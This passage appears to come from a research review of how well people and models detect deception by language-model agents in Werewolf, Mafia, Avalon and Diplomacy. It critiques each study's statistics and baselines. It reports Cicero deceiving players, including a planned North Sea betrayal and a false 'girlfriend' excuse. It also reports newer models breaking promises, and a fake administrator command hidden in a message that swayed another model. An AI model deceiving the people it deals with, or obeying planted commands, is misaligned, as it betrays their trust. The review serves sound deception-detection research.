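| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% | 75.2% | 0.651 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0.528 | 4.1% |

People voted best, but they led MaKTO by only 2.9 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points even if all 484 votes were independent, which they aren't, because each game contributed nine or ten. The two trained models were slightly better than people at judging which side players were on. These models were arguably about as good as the experts at this task, though they had trained on games from the same pool of players and may have learned some of their habits. The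 untrained models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

All the werewolves in these 51 games were people, so the table compares detectors but doesn't show whether a model is harder to catch than a person. Ye and colleagues' games between people and models are more relevant to that question. They recruited 14 people who had each played over 1,000 games. In 20 games, people played one side and copies of MaKTO played the other. The human villagers won three of ten games against MaKTO werewolves, and the MaKTO villagers won five of ten against human werewolves.

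People won only three of ten games against MaKTO werewolves, but interpreting that result requires knowing how often the same people beat human werewolves. If human werewolves also win 70% of the time at this level of play, MaKTO is an ordinary opponent. The sample is also small. With only ten games, the 95% interval for the werewolves' win rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

In another 30 games, two to seven people played with several models, and the researchers assigned players at random. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games and the people averaged 54%, but those rates combine games as villager and as werewolf, so they don't isolate deception. The players in both sets of games also had to say whether each other participant was a person or an AI. They were right about MaKTO 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. These bot-identification rates show that MaKTO passes for a human player,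 but they don't measure how well it passes for a villager when it is a werewolf.

### What a fair baseline holds fixed

The Mafia recruits won roughly as often as they would have by choosing whom to eliminate at random, while the Werewolf experts voted correctly three times out of four. The same model could therefore seem much better at deception when playing against the recruits than against the experts. Neither figure would be a sound baseline for a new experiment, and small changes in the rules can matter nearly as much as who is playing. In the ten-player Mafia game, holding a vote before the first killing cuts the bystanders' chance of winning by random choice from 30% to 22%. Adding a seer changes what the villagers know, and revealing the roles of dead players changes what they can infer from old votes. The baseline games need the same number of players, the same roles and the same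 order of play as the games with a model.

The human deceivers need to be as experienced as the detectors. It is easy to overlook their experience when recruiting, and some may be playing a werewolf for the first time. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people judged videos of the same small group of speakers and were right 55.7% of the time on average. The study could not reliably measure differences in skill between the judges, but some speakers were consistently easier to catch than others. If the same holds in games, a baseline with a handful of human deceivers mostly measures how good those particular people are at lying. It would be better for many people to play the deceiver once or twice each than for a few to play it every time.

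Time limits and medium can favour either side. Two and a half minutes is short for a person who has to read, think and type, but a model can write a fluent defence in seconds. Experts who stop to write down their reasoning may vote more carefully than they would in an ordinary game. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see, so a baseline from spoken games doesn't apply to a text chat. If the model plays by text, the human deceivers must too, with the same length limits and turn order. Detectors should also have the same access to earlier messages in both conditions.

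Players' expectations about machines are harder to control. If players expect a machine only in the games that contain one, the all-human and mixed games differ in what players expect as well as in who the deceiver is. The simplest remedy is to tell everyone that any participant may be a person or a model, and to decide at random which of the two gets the deceiver's role. Asking players to identify the AI is still useful, but the question should come after the last vote in both kinds of game, because asking earlier may change how they play.

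## Asking players to mark lies in Diplomacy games with Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play Diplomacy against Cicero, an AI that Meta built in 2022, and asked them to mark every message they received as the truth or a lie. Players suspected Cicero's messages about twice as often as they suspected each other's. Nobody recorded which of Cicero's messages were deceptive, so we can't tell how many of these suspicions were correct or whether people are good at catching a lying AI.

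### How Cicero planned moves and wrote messages

Cicero is old for a language-model agent. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny today, and Meta trained it further on messages from 40,408 online Diplomacy games. A separate planning program chose the moves and the language model only wrote messages to fit them, unlike a chatbot that plays the whole game itself.

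In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain how Cicero's planner and language model worked together. Cicero first predicted what every player would do from the board and the conversations so far. The planner refined those predictions and chose orders for both Cicero and the player it was about to message. The researchers call these two sets of orders an intent. The language model then wrote candidate messages to fit the intent. If the intent had Cicero entering Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the message might ask the neighbour to support the move. Filters discarded messages that seemed nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

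Getting Cicero's messages to match its plan was difficult because people lie in Diplomacy. If a player in the training data promised to support an ally and then attacked, pairing the promise with the attack would have taught the language model to write friendly promises while the planner prepared attacks. The researchers instead used another model to infer which orders each message implied, and paired the message with those orders. Before training this labelling model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. A turn scored as dishonest if someone was likely to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). On a small test set, the implied orders matched the messages 97% of the time.

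During play, Cicero based its messages on the orders it intended to submit, so they were honest only about its plan for the current turn at the moment of writing. Cicero recalculated its intended orders whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest ones at the end of the turn. It could therefore promise England a move, change its plan after hearing from Germany and never tell England. Its intended orders for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner, so a promise of a lasting alliance did not reflect an actual plan.

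The filters also let through messages they should have blocked. The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the contradictory messages in a set of 1,013 that experts had labelled. Another filter removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero could avoid mentioning an attack without saying anything false.

Cicero did not classify incoming messages as honest or deceptive. Instead, the planner predicted each player $i$'s behaviour by looking for the policy $\pi_i$ (a probability for each possible set of orders) that maximises

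$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is how well the player can expect to do given the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\tau_i$ is how people tend to play after a similar conversation, $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets how much that departure counts. A promise affects $\tau_i$ because people often do what they say, but the first term shifts the prediction towards whatever is in the player's interest. Cicero therefore gave less weight to a promise if keeping it would hurt the player who made it.

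In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero played France, and England offered to leave the English Channel if Cicero moved its units out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept those units in place because moving them would have left it too exposed. This was a sensible response to possible deception, but a tester couldn't score it as lie detection because Cicero never classified England's offer as a lie or the truth.

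### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's website presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes a similar view to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team, and states that Cicero generally would not lie about what it was doing because its messages followed its plans.

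Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagree, and call Cicero "an expert liar". By deception they mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or intentions of its own. They looked through transcripts of Cicero's games and describe four cases:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
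- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

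The girlfriend message is plainly false, but it had nothing to do with orders, so tying messages to planned orders didn't prevent it. The second and third cases are roughly what one would expect from a system that kept replanning and had no real plan behind its longer-term promises, so Cicero may not have been planning an attack when it made those agreements. The North Sea case is harder to excuse because a later change of plan can't explain it. As Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had planned the betrayal with Germany before it reassured England.

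These cases are enough to reject a Cicero developer's claim, quoted by Park and colleagues, that the agent would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. They don't show how often Cicero deceived people. Park and colleagues selected the examples and give no rate of deception for Cicero or for the people it played against, so the evidence doesn't support calling Cicero an "expert liar".

Meta also claimed that Cicero passed as a human player. It had entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people between August and October 2022, without telling them that an AI was in their particular game. Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during play suggested that anyone suspected an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. This is weak evidence, because people who aren't expecting a machine have little reason to look for one, and those who suspect one may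 not mention it. Brown and colleagues explain that the researchers didn't tell players because some people in earlier games without chat had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it.

### Twenty-four games with marked messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that they would face a computer. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid each at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each of the 24 games, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. Across all games, people filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99. Some people played more than once. Games typically lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

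People marked each message they sent as the truth, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as the truth or a lie, following the method of Peskov and colleagues. They also recorded which opponents they thought were AIs. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned orders so that the researchers could see whether the conversation changed those plans. Players and Cicero exchanged 27,665 messages.

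| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Software flagged a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | no marks | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | no marks | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | no marks | no marks | 77 (0.6%) |

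(The rows add up to 41 more messages than the reported total, which is too small a discrepancy to matter here.)

The same players judged messages from Cicero and from other people, so the gap between the 14.4% and 7.1% suspicion rates is unlikely to come from some players being more suspicious in general. These rates don't measure how often the players' suspicions were correct.

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. The table divides each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient. This gives rates of 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people, a difference of between two and three times rather than the sixfold difference in the published rates. The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero strategically, believing that it doesn't hold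 grudges.

### How often people caught other people

Only the messages between people have marks from both the sender and the recipient:

| | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender marked a lie** | 5 | 40 |
| **Sender did not** | 157 | 2,074 |

Of the 162 suspicions, five were correct, so precision was

$$\frac{5}{162}\approx 3.1\%.$$

Of the 45 lies, recipients caught five, so recall was

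$$\frac{5}{45}\approx 11.1\%.$$

The F-score is about 0.05. Suppose that recipients had instead picked 162 messages at random. The expected number of lies among them would be

$$162\times\frac{45}{2276}\approx 3.2.$$

Recipients suspected five of the 45 lies (11%) and 7% of the other messages. With so few lies, the difference could easily be luck. Random marking would catch 3.2 lies on average, and five or more about one time in five. Even if we treat the lies as independent, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 5% to 24%.

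Wongkamjan and colleagues write that people correctly identified five lies, or 0.2%. That percentage is a share of all 2,276 messages, not just the lies, so perfect detection would have scored only 2%. Quoting the 0.2% as a detection rate would understate how well people did by a factor of more than 50.

The labels may be part of the problem, since experts and senders rarely agreed on which messages were lies. Lies between people were also rarer here than in Peskov and colleagues' all-human games, where senders marked 4.9% of messages as lies. Two or three people playing among strong bots may have had more reason to cooperate, and ten minutes is not long to negotiate with six countries. These numbers are therefore a very uncertain human baseline for these games, and they don't measure how well people detect each other's lies when all the players are human.

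### Why nobody knows how often players caught Cicero

Cicero did not mark its own lies, so nobody can check how many of the 1,005 suspicions about its messages were right. If 1% of its messages to people were deceptive, that makes about 70 messages, and at least 93% of the suspicions were wrong. If 14% were deceptive, nearly all of the suspicions could have been right.

Wongkamjan and colleagues compare Cicero with people using the broken commitments that their software flagged, rather than lie marks. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. They conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero.

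But the software's precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.71 are based on only 28 lies. The 95% intervals are roughly 36% to 66% for precision and 53% to 85% for recall. The software wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that experts considered honest, or 0.4%. If that error rate were the same for every sender, about 28 of the 53 flags against Cicero would be false alarms, as would about 9 of the 35 flags between people. The gap between Cicero and people would then be wider than it appears.

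However, the error rate may differ by sender. The software had particular trouble with short replies such as "Sure", sometimes extracting moves that nobody had agreed to. If people write more such replies than Cicero does, the software would flag honest people more often than it flags an honest Cicero. The expert check mixed messages from people and Cicero, so its overall precision and recall don't show whether the error rates differ.

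The software also misses false promises that name no move, and it checks only as far back as the previous message. It could therefore miss most of what Park and colleagues found, such as a false offer of protection or a broken non-aggression agreement. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore compatible with their examples.

A small check in the appendix comes closest to measuring a real detection rate. Experts labelled 1,868 messages that people had received in four of the games and considered 12 of them lies. Recipients had suspected 289 of the messages, including 5 of those 12, so they caught 42% of the lies with a precision of 1.7%. Picking 289 messages at random would catch about two of the 12 on average, and five or more only around 3% of the time.

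This is better evidence of some skill than the comparison with senders' own marks. But it rests on only 12 lies, and the experts' view of what counts as a lie may be closer to the recipients' than to the senders'. The published counts also don't separate Cicero's messages from people's, so they don't show that players caught 42% of Cicero's lies.

Testers could in principle have labelled Cicero's messages as true or false by saving the intent it computed before writing each message and comparing the two. A message that contradicted the intent would be false when Cicero sent it, whereas one that matched the intent but not the final orders would reflect a change of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues saved Cicero's intents from before the talks, but used them to study persuasion. This labelling would miss false claims of friendship, and it wouldn't work for a chatbot that has no separate plan to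 save.

In the later paper *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues face the same problem when they test a detector of deceptive proposals on Meta's collection of Diplomacy games, which has no thorough deception labels. People can check the messages the detector flags to measure its precision, but nobody can tell how many lies it missed.

### Suspecting a lie or recognising a bot

Players may have suspected Cicero's messages because they had recognised it as a bot. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players' average F-score for identifying the bot rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that people can identify the bot reliably, though not perfectly.

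That conclusion needs a chance rate, because most opponents were bots. The 69 human places had six opponents each, which makes 414 opponents to classify. Depending on how many games had two, three or four people, between 262 and 280 of those were Cicero. A player who simply called every opponent a bot would have a recall of 100% and a precision between 63% and 68%, and so, assuming that the reported score treats Cicero as the thing to find, an F-score between

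$$\frac{2\times0.63\times1}{0.63+1}\approx0.78\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\times0.68\times1}{0.68+1}\approx0.81.$$

That is about how well players did at the end of the game. Tossing a coin for each opponent would give about 0.56 to 0.58, close to how players did after the first turn. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that players learned to recognise Cicero, or that they gradually realised most of their opponents were bots and labelled more of them as bots.

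Players were not necessarily guessing. Someone who expected only one or two bots would probably not have called everyone a bot, and a skilled player with 90% precision and 74% recall would also score 0.81. Precision and recall for each turn would distinguish skill from calling everyone a bot, but a single F-score doesn't. Players themselves weren't especially confident. In the survey, 29% of 42 responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs", and 33% disagreed.

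The existing data could help show whether players suspected Cicero because they recognised it as an AI. Players recorded guesses about who was an AI as well as suspicions about messages. If they suspected Cicero less when they believed it was human, and suspected people more when they mistook them for bots, then distrust of machines probably explains part of the gap. If they suspected Cicero equally often whatever they believed it was, then something in its messages or moves is a better explanation. This comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a player might decide an opponent is a bot after catching it in a contradiction.

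Contradictions could plausibly explain why players marked some messages as lies. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the announcement of the system, gives an example in which Cicero contradicts its earlier request that Italy move to Venice, and Brown and colleagues report that the language model often contradicted its earlier conversations before filtering. A player who receives two incompatible messages knows that something is wrong with at least one of them, and may mark it as a lie even if Cicero had merely produced nonsense. The player would be right to suspect that the message was false, but the mark would be a poor measure of whether people can recognise deception.

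Players' distrust also seems to have affected their survey answers and perhaps their moves. In 45% of survey responses, players agreed that human players communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AIs. When Cicero suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Players may have followed fewer of Cicero's suggestions because they distrusted it, or because the suggestions served them badly. Either way, Meta AI's claim that people often preferred working with Cicero over other people doesn't seem to hold once players know that bots are present.

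### Tests with newer models

No Diplomacy study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people or other models to mark newer models' messages as lies. This is a large gap because a current language model that does its own planning and writing has little in common with Cicero, so people may suspect it more or less often than they suspected Cicero.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest later test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, where general-purpose language models played full Diplomacy against each other. To measure reliability, the researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between.

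These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, because they are shares of promises, while Cicero's is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promise. Many of the broken promises may also be mistakes rather than deception. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the models had particular trouble with orders to support another unit. Promises of support were also among those they broke most, at 66% to 76%. A model that promised support and then failed to write a legal order would look deceptive. Duffy and colleagues checked the judging on 50 messages and found 84% agreement between judges, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.5. But all the judges were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so this check would not reveal mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

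A separate experiment comes closer to measuring whether models believe lies. Duffy and colleagues started a game with every other country regarding Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral Small played all the other countries. Lying got a country to stop rating Turkey as an enemy 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command hidden in the message did so 31% of the time. This measures the credulity of a single, fairly small model. It is weak evidence about detection, because a country that still treated Turkey as an enemy might have recognised the lie or might have ignored the message.

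In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared the styles of people and newer models using eight tactics, which include compliments, apologies and reasoning about moves, but not lying. They found that models negotiate differently from people, and that further training on human messages can make the models' style more human. Such training could help in repeating the Cicero experiment, because if players can't recognise the machine by its style, a tester has a better chance of finding out whether they distrust its lies or just its manner.

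## Counting votes when people play hidden-role games with a language model

In Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon, people can vote against a language model that is secretly working against them, and testers can check the game's records to see whether those votes were right. This should let testers count how often people catch the model, a count that the Cicero games lack. But no study appears to have published how often people vote against a hostile model compared with a hostile person. Researchers have instead reported how often the model's team won, how many votes the model received across all its roles, or how often people could tell that it was a machine.

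### One hidden machine in a Mafia chat

The most useful data come from the 21 Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran with 64 people. The players knew that a language model would be taking part. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even when Meta released it in 2024.

An agent in an open chat has to decide when to speak as well as what to say, so this one used a separate model call for each. In the first call, the model chose whether to send a message or wait. It was prompted to talk more if the agent had sent less than its share of the messages so far, and to listen if the agent had sent more. If the model chose to speak, it wrote one short, casual sentence in the second call. The agent then waited about a second per word before posting, to imitate typing.

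The agent's timing worked well. It sent 4.28 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for a person, which probably protected it because groups tended to vote out whoever talked most. Its wording was less convincing, with messages averaging 10.7 words compared with 4.2 for people, and it repeated itself about twice as often.

After each game, the researchers asked the human players which participant was the AI, and 59.6% of the answers were right. Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that people "struggle to detect the agent". That is a strange reading of the number. If every person in a game guessed at random among the other players, one person per game would be right on average, whatever the size of the group. People filled about 144 places across the 21 games, so the chance rate is

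$$\frac{21}{144}\approx 14.6\%.$$

People therefore identified the agent about four times as often as they would have by guessing, though they were far from perfect.

Practice may explain some of this. People played 2.25 games each on average and learned after every game which player had been the AI, so by their second game they knew how it wrote. Players in the same chat could also have discussed who the bot was, in which case their answers aren't independent. Splitting the 59.6% into first and later games would show how well the agent passes as human with people who haven't played with it before.

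A text classifier separated the agent's messages from human ones with an F-score of 0.98. It converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for a combination of those numbers that divided the two groups. Eckhaus and colleagues don't describe testing it on games it hadn't seen, and with only 211 messages from the agent, it may have learned patterns specific to those games. Still, a high score is plausible because message length alone would often identify the agent.

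The same method separated mafia messages from bystander messages with an F-score of 0.88, but this may not show that it can detect lies. Only the mafia write and see messages at night, and the method could also tell night messages from day messages (F-score 0.91). Unless the researchers left out the night messages, the classifier could identify many mafia messages by recognising talk about whom to kill.

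The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander, but this is weak evidence of how well it deceives. If the researchers assigned roles at random, the agent was mafia in only five or six of the 21 games. If it won three games out of six, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from 19% to 81%. The agent's results also aren't independent of people's results, because it always had at least one human partner when it was mafia, and they won or lost together. A skilled partner could win for both of them even after the group had voted the agent out.

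Eckhaus and colleagues released every vote with its timestamp, so anyone could count how often bystanders voted for the agent when it was mafia and how often they voted for its human partner in the same game. That would be the right comparison, but five or six games are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### Team wins in Avalon and Werewolf

In Avalon, AI agents seem to have hurt their own team. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, randomly assigned groups to three conditions with different numbers of AI agents on the evil team. Evil teams with an AI did much worse than all-human evil teams, and the team of one person and one AI did worst. The thesis's abstract doesn't include win rates or the number of games, so the finding is more useful as a lead for other researchers than as evidence.

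The mixed team did worse than the team of two agents, which suggests that coordination was part of the problem. If the agents were simply bad liars, two of them should do worse than one. Poor coordination can expose evil players when, for example, both join a team of three and both hand in a fail. Everyone sees two fails, and the one good player on that team knows who is evil. An evil team can lose through a tactical mistake like this without anyone catching it in a lie. Two copies of the same model may anticipate each other more easily than a person and a model can.

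It also matters whether any language models played on the good side. If only evil teams had them, a good player who recognised a model would know it was evil, however well it lied.

Werewolf games with newer models have a different weakness in that each game had only one human player. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 games in which one person played with seven models. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a witch. Twelve people took part, chosen from 20 recruits partly by their scores on an assertiveness questionnaire.

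| The person's side | Games | That side's wins | Wins by the same side in comparison games between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 7 (70%) | 90% of 20 games |
| Werewolves | 10 | 8 (80%) | 45% of 20 games |

Only the first row covers people playing against model werewolves, and the person cast only one of up to six village votes. He et al. measured how often the models correctly identified other players' roles but don't report this for the people.

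A correct vote can be weak evidence that the voter detected deception. In one of the published games, the seer, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, spoke first and hinted that its information from the night made player 8 look bad. Two other village models then asked to hear player 8's explanation. The human villager, who had no information of their own, said that they were "more suspicious of P8". All six village players voted for player 8, who was a werewolf. The human voted correctly, but may only have believed the seer.

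The second row, where models judge a person, suggests that people are harder to catch than models. Werewolf teams with a human member won 80% of games, compared with 45% when both werewolves were models. If who played the werewolves made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The human werewolf also had a model as a partner, which may have contributed to the team's wins.

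He and colleagues included some 2026 models in their games, such as Gemini 3.5 and DeepSeek V4. But in the game just described, those two were on the village side, and the werewolves were two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The researchers ranked models from persuasive to compliant, and the werewolves in their comparison games for human villagers also appear to have been OpenAI's older models. Nobody seems to have published how often people vote for a current model when it is the werewolf. The parity that Eckhaus and colleagues report and the poor results in the Princeton thesis are not estimates for such a model.

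*Human vs LLM* (Tinke and von Mentlen, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o in a custom deduction game in which players ask questions to identify a target. GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games and needed 9 questions, compared with 17 for people. This measures efficient questioning, and the reported results include no votes against a deceiver or judgements about lies, so the study has little bearing on how well players detect deception.

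### Votes against innocent machines

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted human votes in *CaM-Wolf*. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf, each game with four AI agents and no other people. Ten had played before, four knew only the rules, and two knew nothing about the game. The agents spoke through animated faces with synthetic voices, so the volunteers almost certainly knew they were playing with machines.

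The researchers drew the four agents from five types. Three types used GPT-4o with prompting methods, and the other two, LSPO and the researchers' own CaM-Wolf, used further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Agent | Underlying model | Human votes against it per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 20.0% |
| ReCon | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 22.7% |
| SLA | GPT-4o | 0.39 | 38.8% |
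| LSPO | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.08 | 42.9% |
| CaM-Wolf | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.05 | 46.8% |

Zhang and colleagues don't separate votes against werewolves from votes against villagers, so the table doesn't measure detection. They present the low figure for CaM-Wolf as success at avoiding suspicion, which is fair.

It is possible to work out some limits, though. A five-player game presumably has one werewolf, because two would equal the villagers in number as soon as one villager was out. If the researchers assigned roles at random, a ReAct agent was the werewolf in about 20% of its games, and the person was in another 20%. Suppose that people voted for ReAct in every one of those games. To reach 0.88 overall, they must still have voted for it in

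$$\frac{0.88-0.20-0.20}{0.60}=80\%$$

of the games in which both of them were innocent. People weren't catching ReAct's lies. Something about how it talked or voted made them want it out almost regardless of its role.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for CaM-Wolf. People voted for it in at most $0.05/0.20=25\%$ of the games where it was the werewolf, and that assumes every human vote against it came in those games. This is the closest these studies come to a human detection rate for a model werewolf, and it's low. It is also imprecise, because each type of agent played about 64 games, so 0.05 votes per game is about three votes in total. There is no human baseline for comparison, because each game had only one person, who never faced a human werewolf.

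The three GPT-4o agents received between 0.39 and 0.88 votes per game. Since they share a model, the difference must come largely from the prompting. A report of how often people catch GPT-4o is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the agent built around the model.

### People can find the machine and still miss the lie

Two studies outside the usual hidden-role games almost completely separate the skill of recognising machines from the skill of finding deceivers. In one, every machine is an enemy, so players only need to recognise machines. In the other, players know that everyone they talk to is a machine, so they only need to find the deceiver.

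In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played DoppelBot, a chat game in which each student has an AI double. The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini and imitated the students' names, hobbies and slang. Three to five students faced an equal number of doubles and tried to vote them all out. The doubles received 79.3% of votes on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the students had filled in worksheets that made the doubles more like them. The improvement could be due to chance ($p=0.10$).

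These rates look much better than the 59.6% in the Mafia chat, but the chance rate is also much higher. With three students and three doubles, a student who votes at random picks a machine three times out of five. Each student can also be nearly certain from the start that the player pretending to be them is a machine. Removing anyone took a majority, so students had to coordinate, and some correct votes may have just followed the group.

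The students learned to rely more on things the doubles couldn't know. Schumacher and colleagues classified 3.0% of messages as using this kind of knowledge on the first day and 15.4% on the second. One student asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat. The AI answered six, but every student knew that only three of the players were human. Such questions work well for identifying a machine, but they wouldn't help players tell a machine werewolf from a machine villager, because both would lack the same knowledge.

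*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested the other skill at an Italian science festival. A visitor asked each of two GPT-4.1 agents up to four questions about an incident, such as an email breach, and then shut one down. Visitors knew that both were machines and that exactly one had permission to deceive them. They chose the deceiver in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so visitors probably had some skill, but very little.

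The deceptive agent asked the visitor a question three times as often as the truthful one and hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent. A simple classifier using such stylistic features identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of sessions. Candussio and colleagues conclude that people overlook a reliable signal. That conclusion is partly unfair to the visitors, because the classifier learned from hundreds of labelled sessions with the same three stories and instructions, while a visitor found out who was lying only after choosing. The agent's habits may also be specific to this prompt and to GPT-4.1.

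The 56.6% isn't comparable with a vote in Mafia, where there are more suspects and other players to listen to. But knowing that both agents were machines didn't make the lies obvious.

### How recognising a machine changes the vote

Players who recognise the machine may vote it out for that reason alone, which raises the apparent detection rate even though no one has noticed a lie. Something similar may have happened to the ReAct agents in Zhang and colleagues' games, although the volunteers knew that all four opponents were machines and still treated them very differently from one another.

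Recognizing the model can also help players detect deception. A player who knows how it usually behaves might notice that it asks more questions back when it is hiding something, as GPT-4.1 did at the festival, though the same habit in a stranger might mean nothing.

Knowing that one player is a language model can also protect the model, because it gives the other players an innocent explanation for odd behaviour. In a sample from the Mafia chat, the agent, playing mafia under the name Jackie, announced twice in the first half-minute that it was still thinking. Another player answered, "Jackie still thinking? we just started". This might suggest stalling if a person did it, but players would expect it from a small language model.

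Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. After seeing a clue, a player should update the odds that someone is mafia to

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{mafia})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{bystander})}.$$

With two mafia members among the seven other players, a bystander starts with odds of 2 to 5, or 0.4, that any given player is mafia. Suppose human mafia members talk evasively 40% of the time and human bystanders 10% (all the rates in this example are invented). Evasive talk from a human multiplies the odds by four, to 1.6, so the bystander should think it 62% likely that the player is mafia. If an AI player talks evasively 60% of the time as mafia and 50% as a bystander, the same behaviour multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability is 32%. A bystander who recognises the AI should therefore drop the accusation, which avoids a mistake if the AI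 is innocent but lets it escape detection if it is mafia.

Discussing who the bot is also leaves players less time to find the killers. In the sample from the Mafia chat, they have two minutes to exchange messages during the day's discussion.

Since recognition can push votes in either direction, the rate of votes against a hostile model isn't enough, even with a human baseline. Testers also need the rate for innocent players of both kinds. Here is an invented example:

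| | Bystanders vote for this player as mafia | Bystanders vote for this player as an innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person** | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| **A model** | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Bystanders are better at telling a guilty person from an innocent one than a guilty model from an innocent one, even though the model gets more votes than the person when both are mafia. The extra votes come from general suspicion of the model. Whether they count as detection depends on the purpose of the test. The first column is the right measure for testing whether a hostile model would survive the vote, while the difference between votes against guilty and innocent players is better for testing whether people can see through the model's lies.

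Hiding the AI agents' presence doesn't reliably remove the problem. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), 44 people played Avalon in groups that included AI agents on the good side. Nobody had told them about the agents, but some noticed.

A better approach is to vary who players believe they face separately from who they actually face. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) did this by labelling some players as AI when everyone was human. Players didn't know their own labels, so any difference in how others treated them had to come from the label. Of the 2,227 participants who answered a follow-up question, only 9.2% said they had doubted that the players labelled as AI really were AI.

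The same design in Werewolf would have four kinds of werewolf, because each could be a person or a model and could be labelled as either. False labels would be harder to maintain than in the bargaining game, because Werewolf is built on conversation and players could test a label by asking, for example, what colour the wall is. After the last vote, testers would have to ask each player whether they had believed the labels, and should expect more players to have doubted them than in the bargaining game.

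## Models as detectors of other models

Games between language models need no human volunteers, so researchers can run thousands of them and ask every player for a private opinion at any point. They measure detection in ways that range from rating each statement to recording the result of a whole game. Some of these researchers suspect that models are improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, mainly because most of the measures also depend on factors other than the ability to detect deception.

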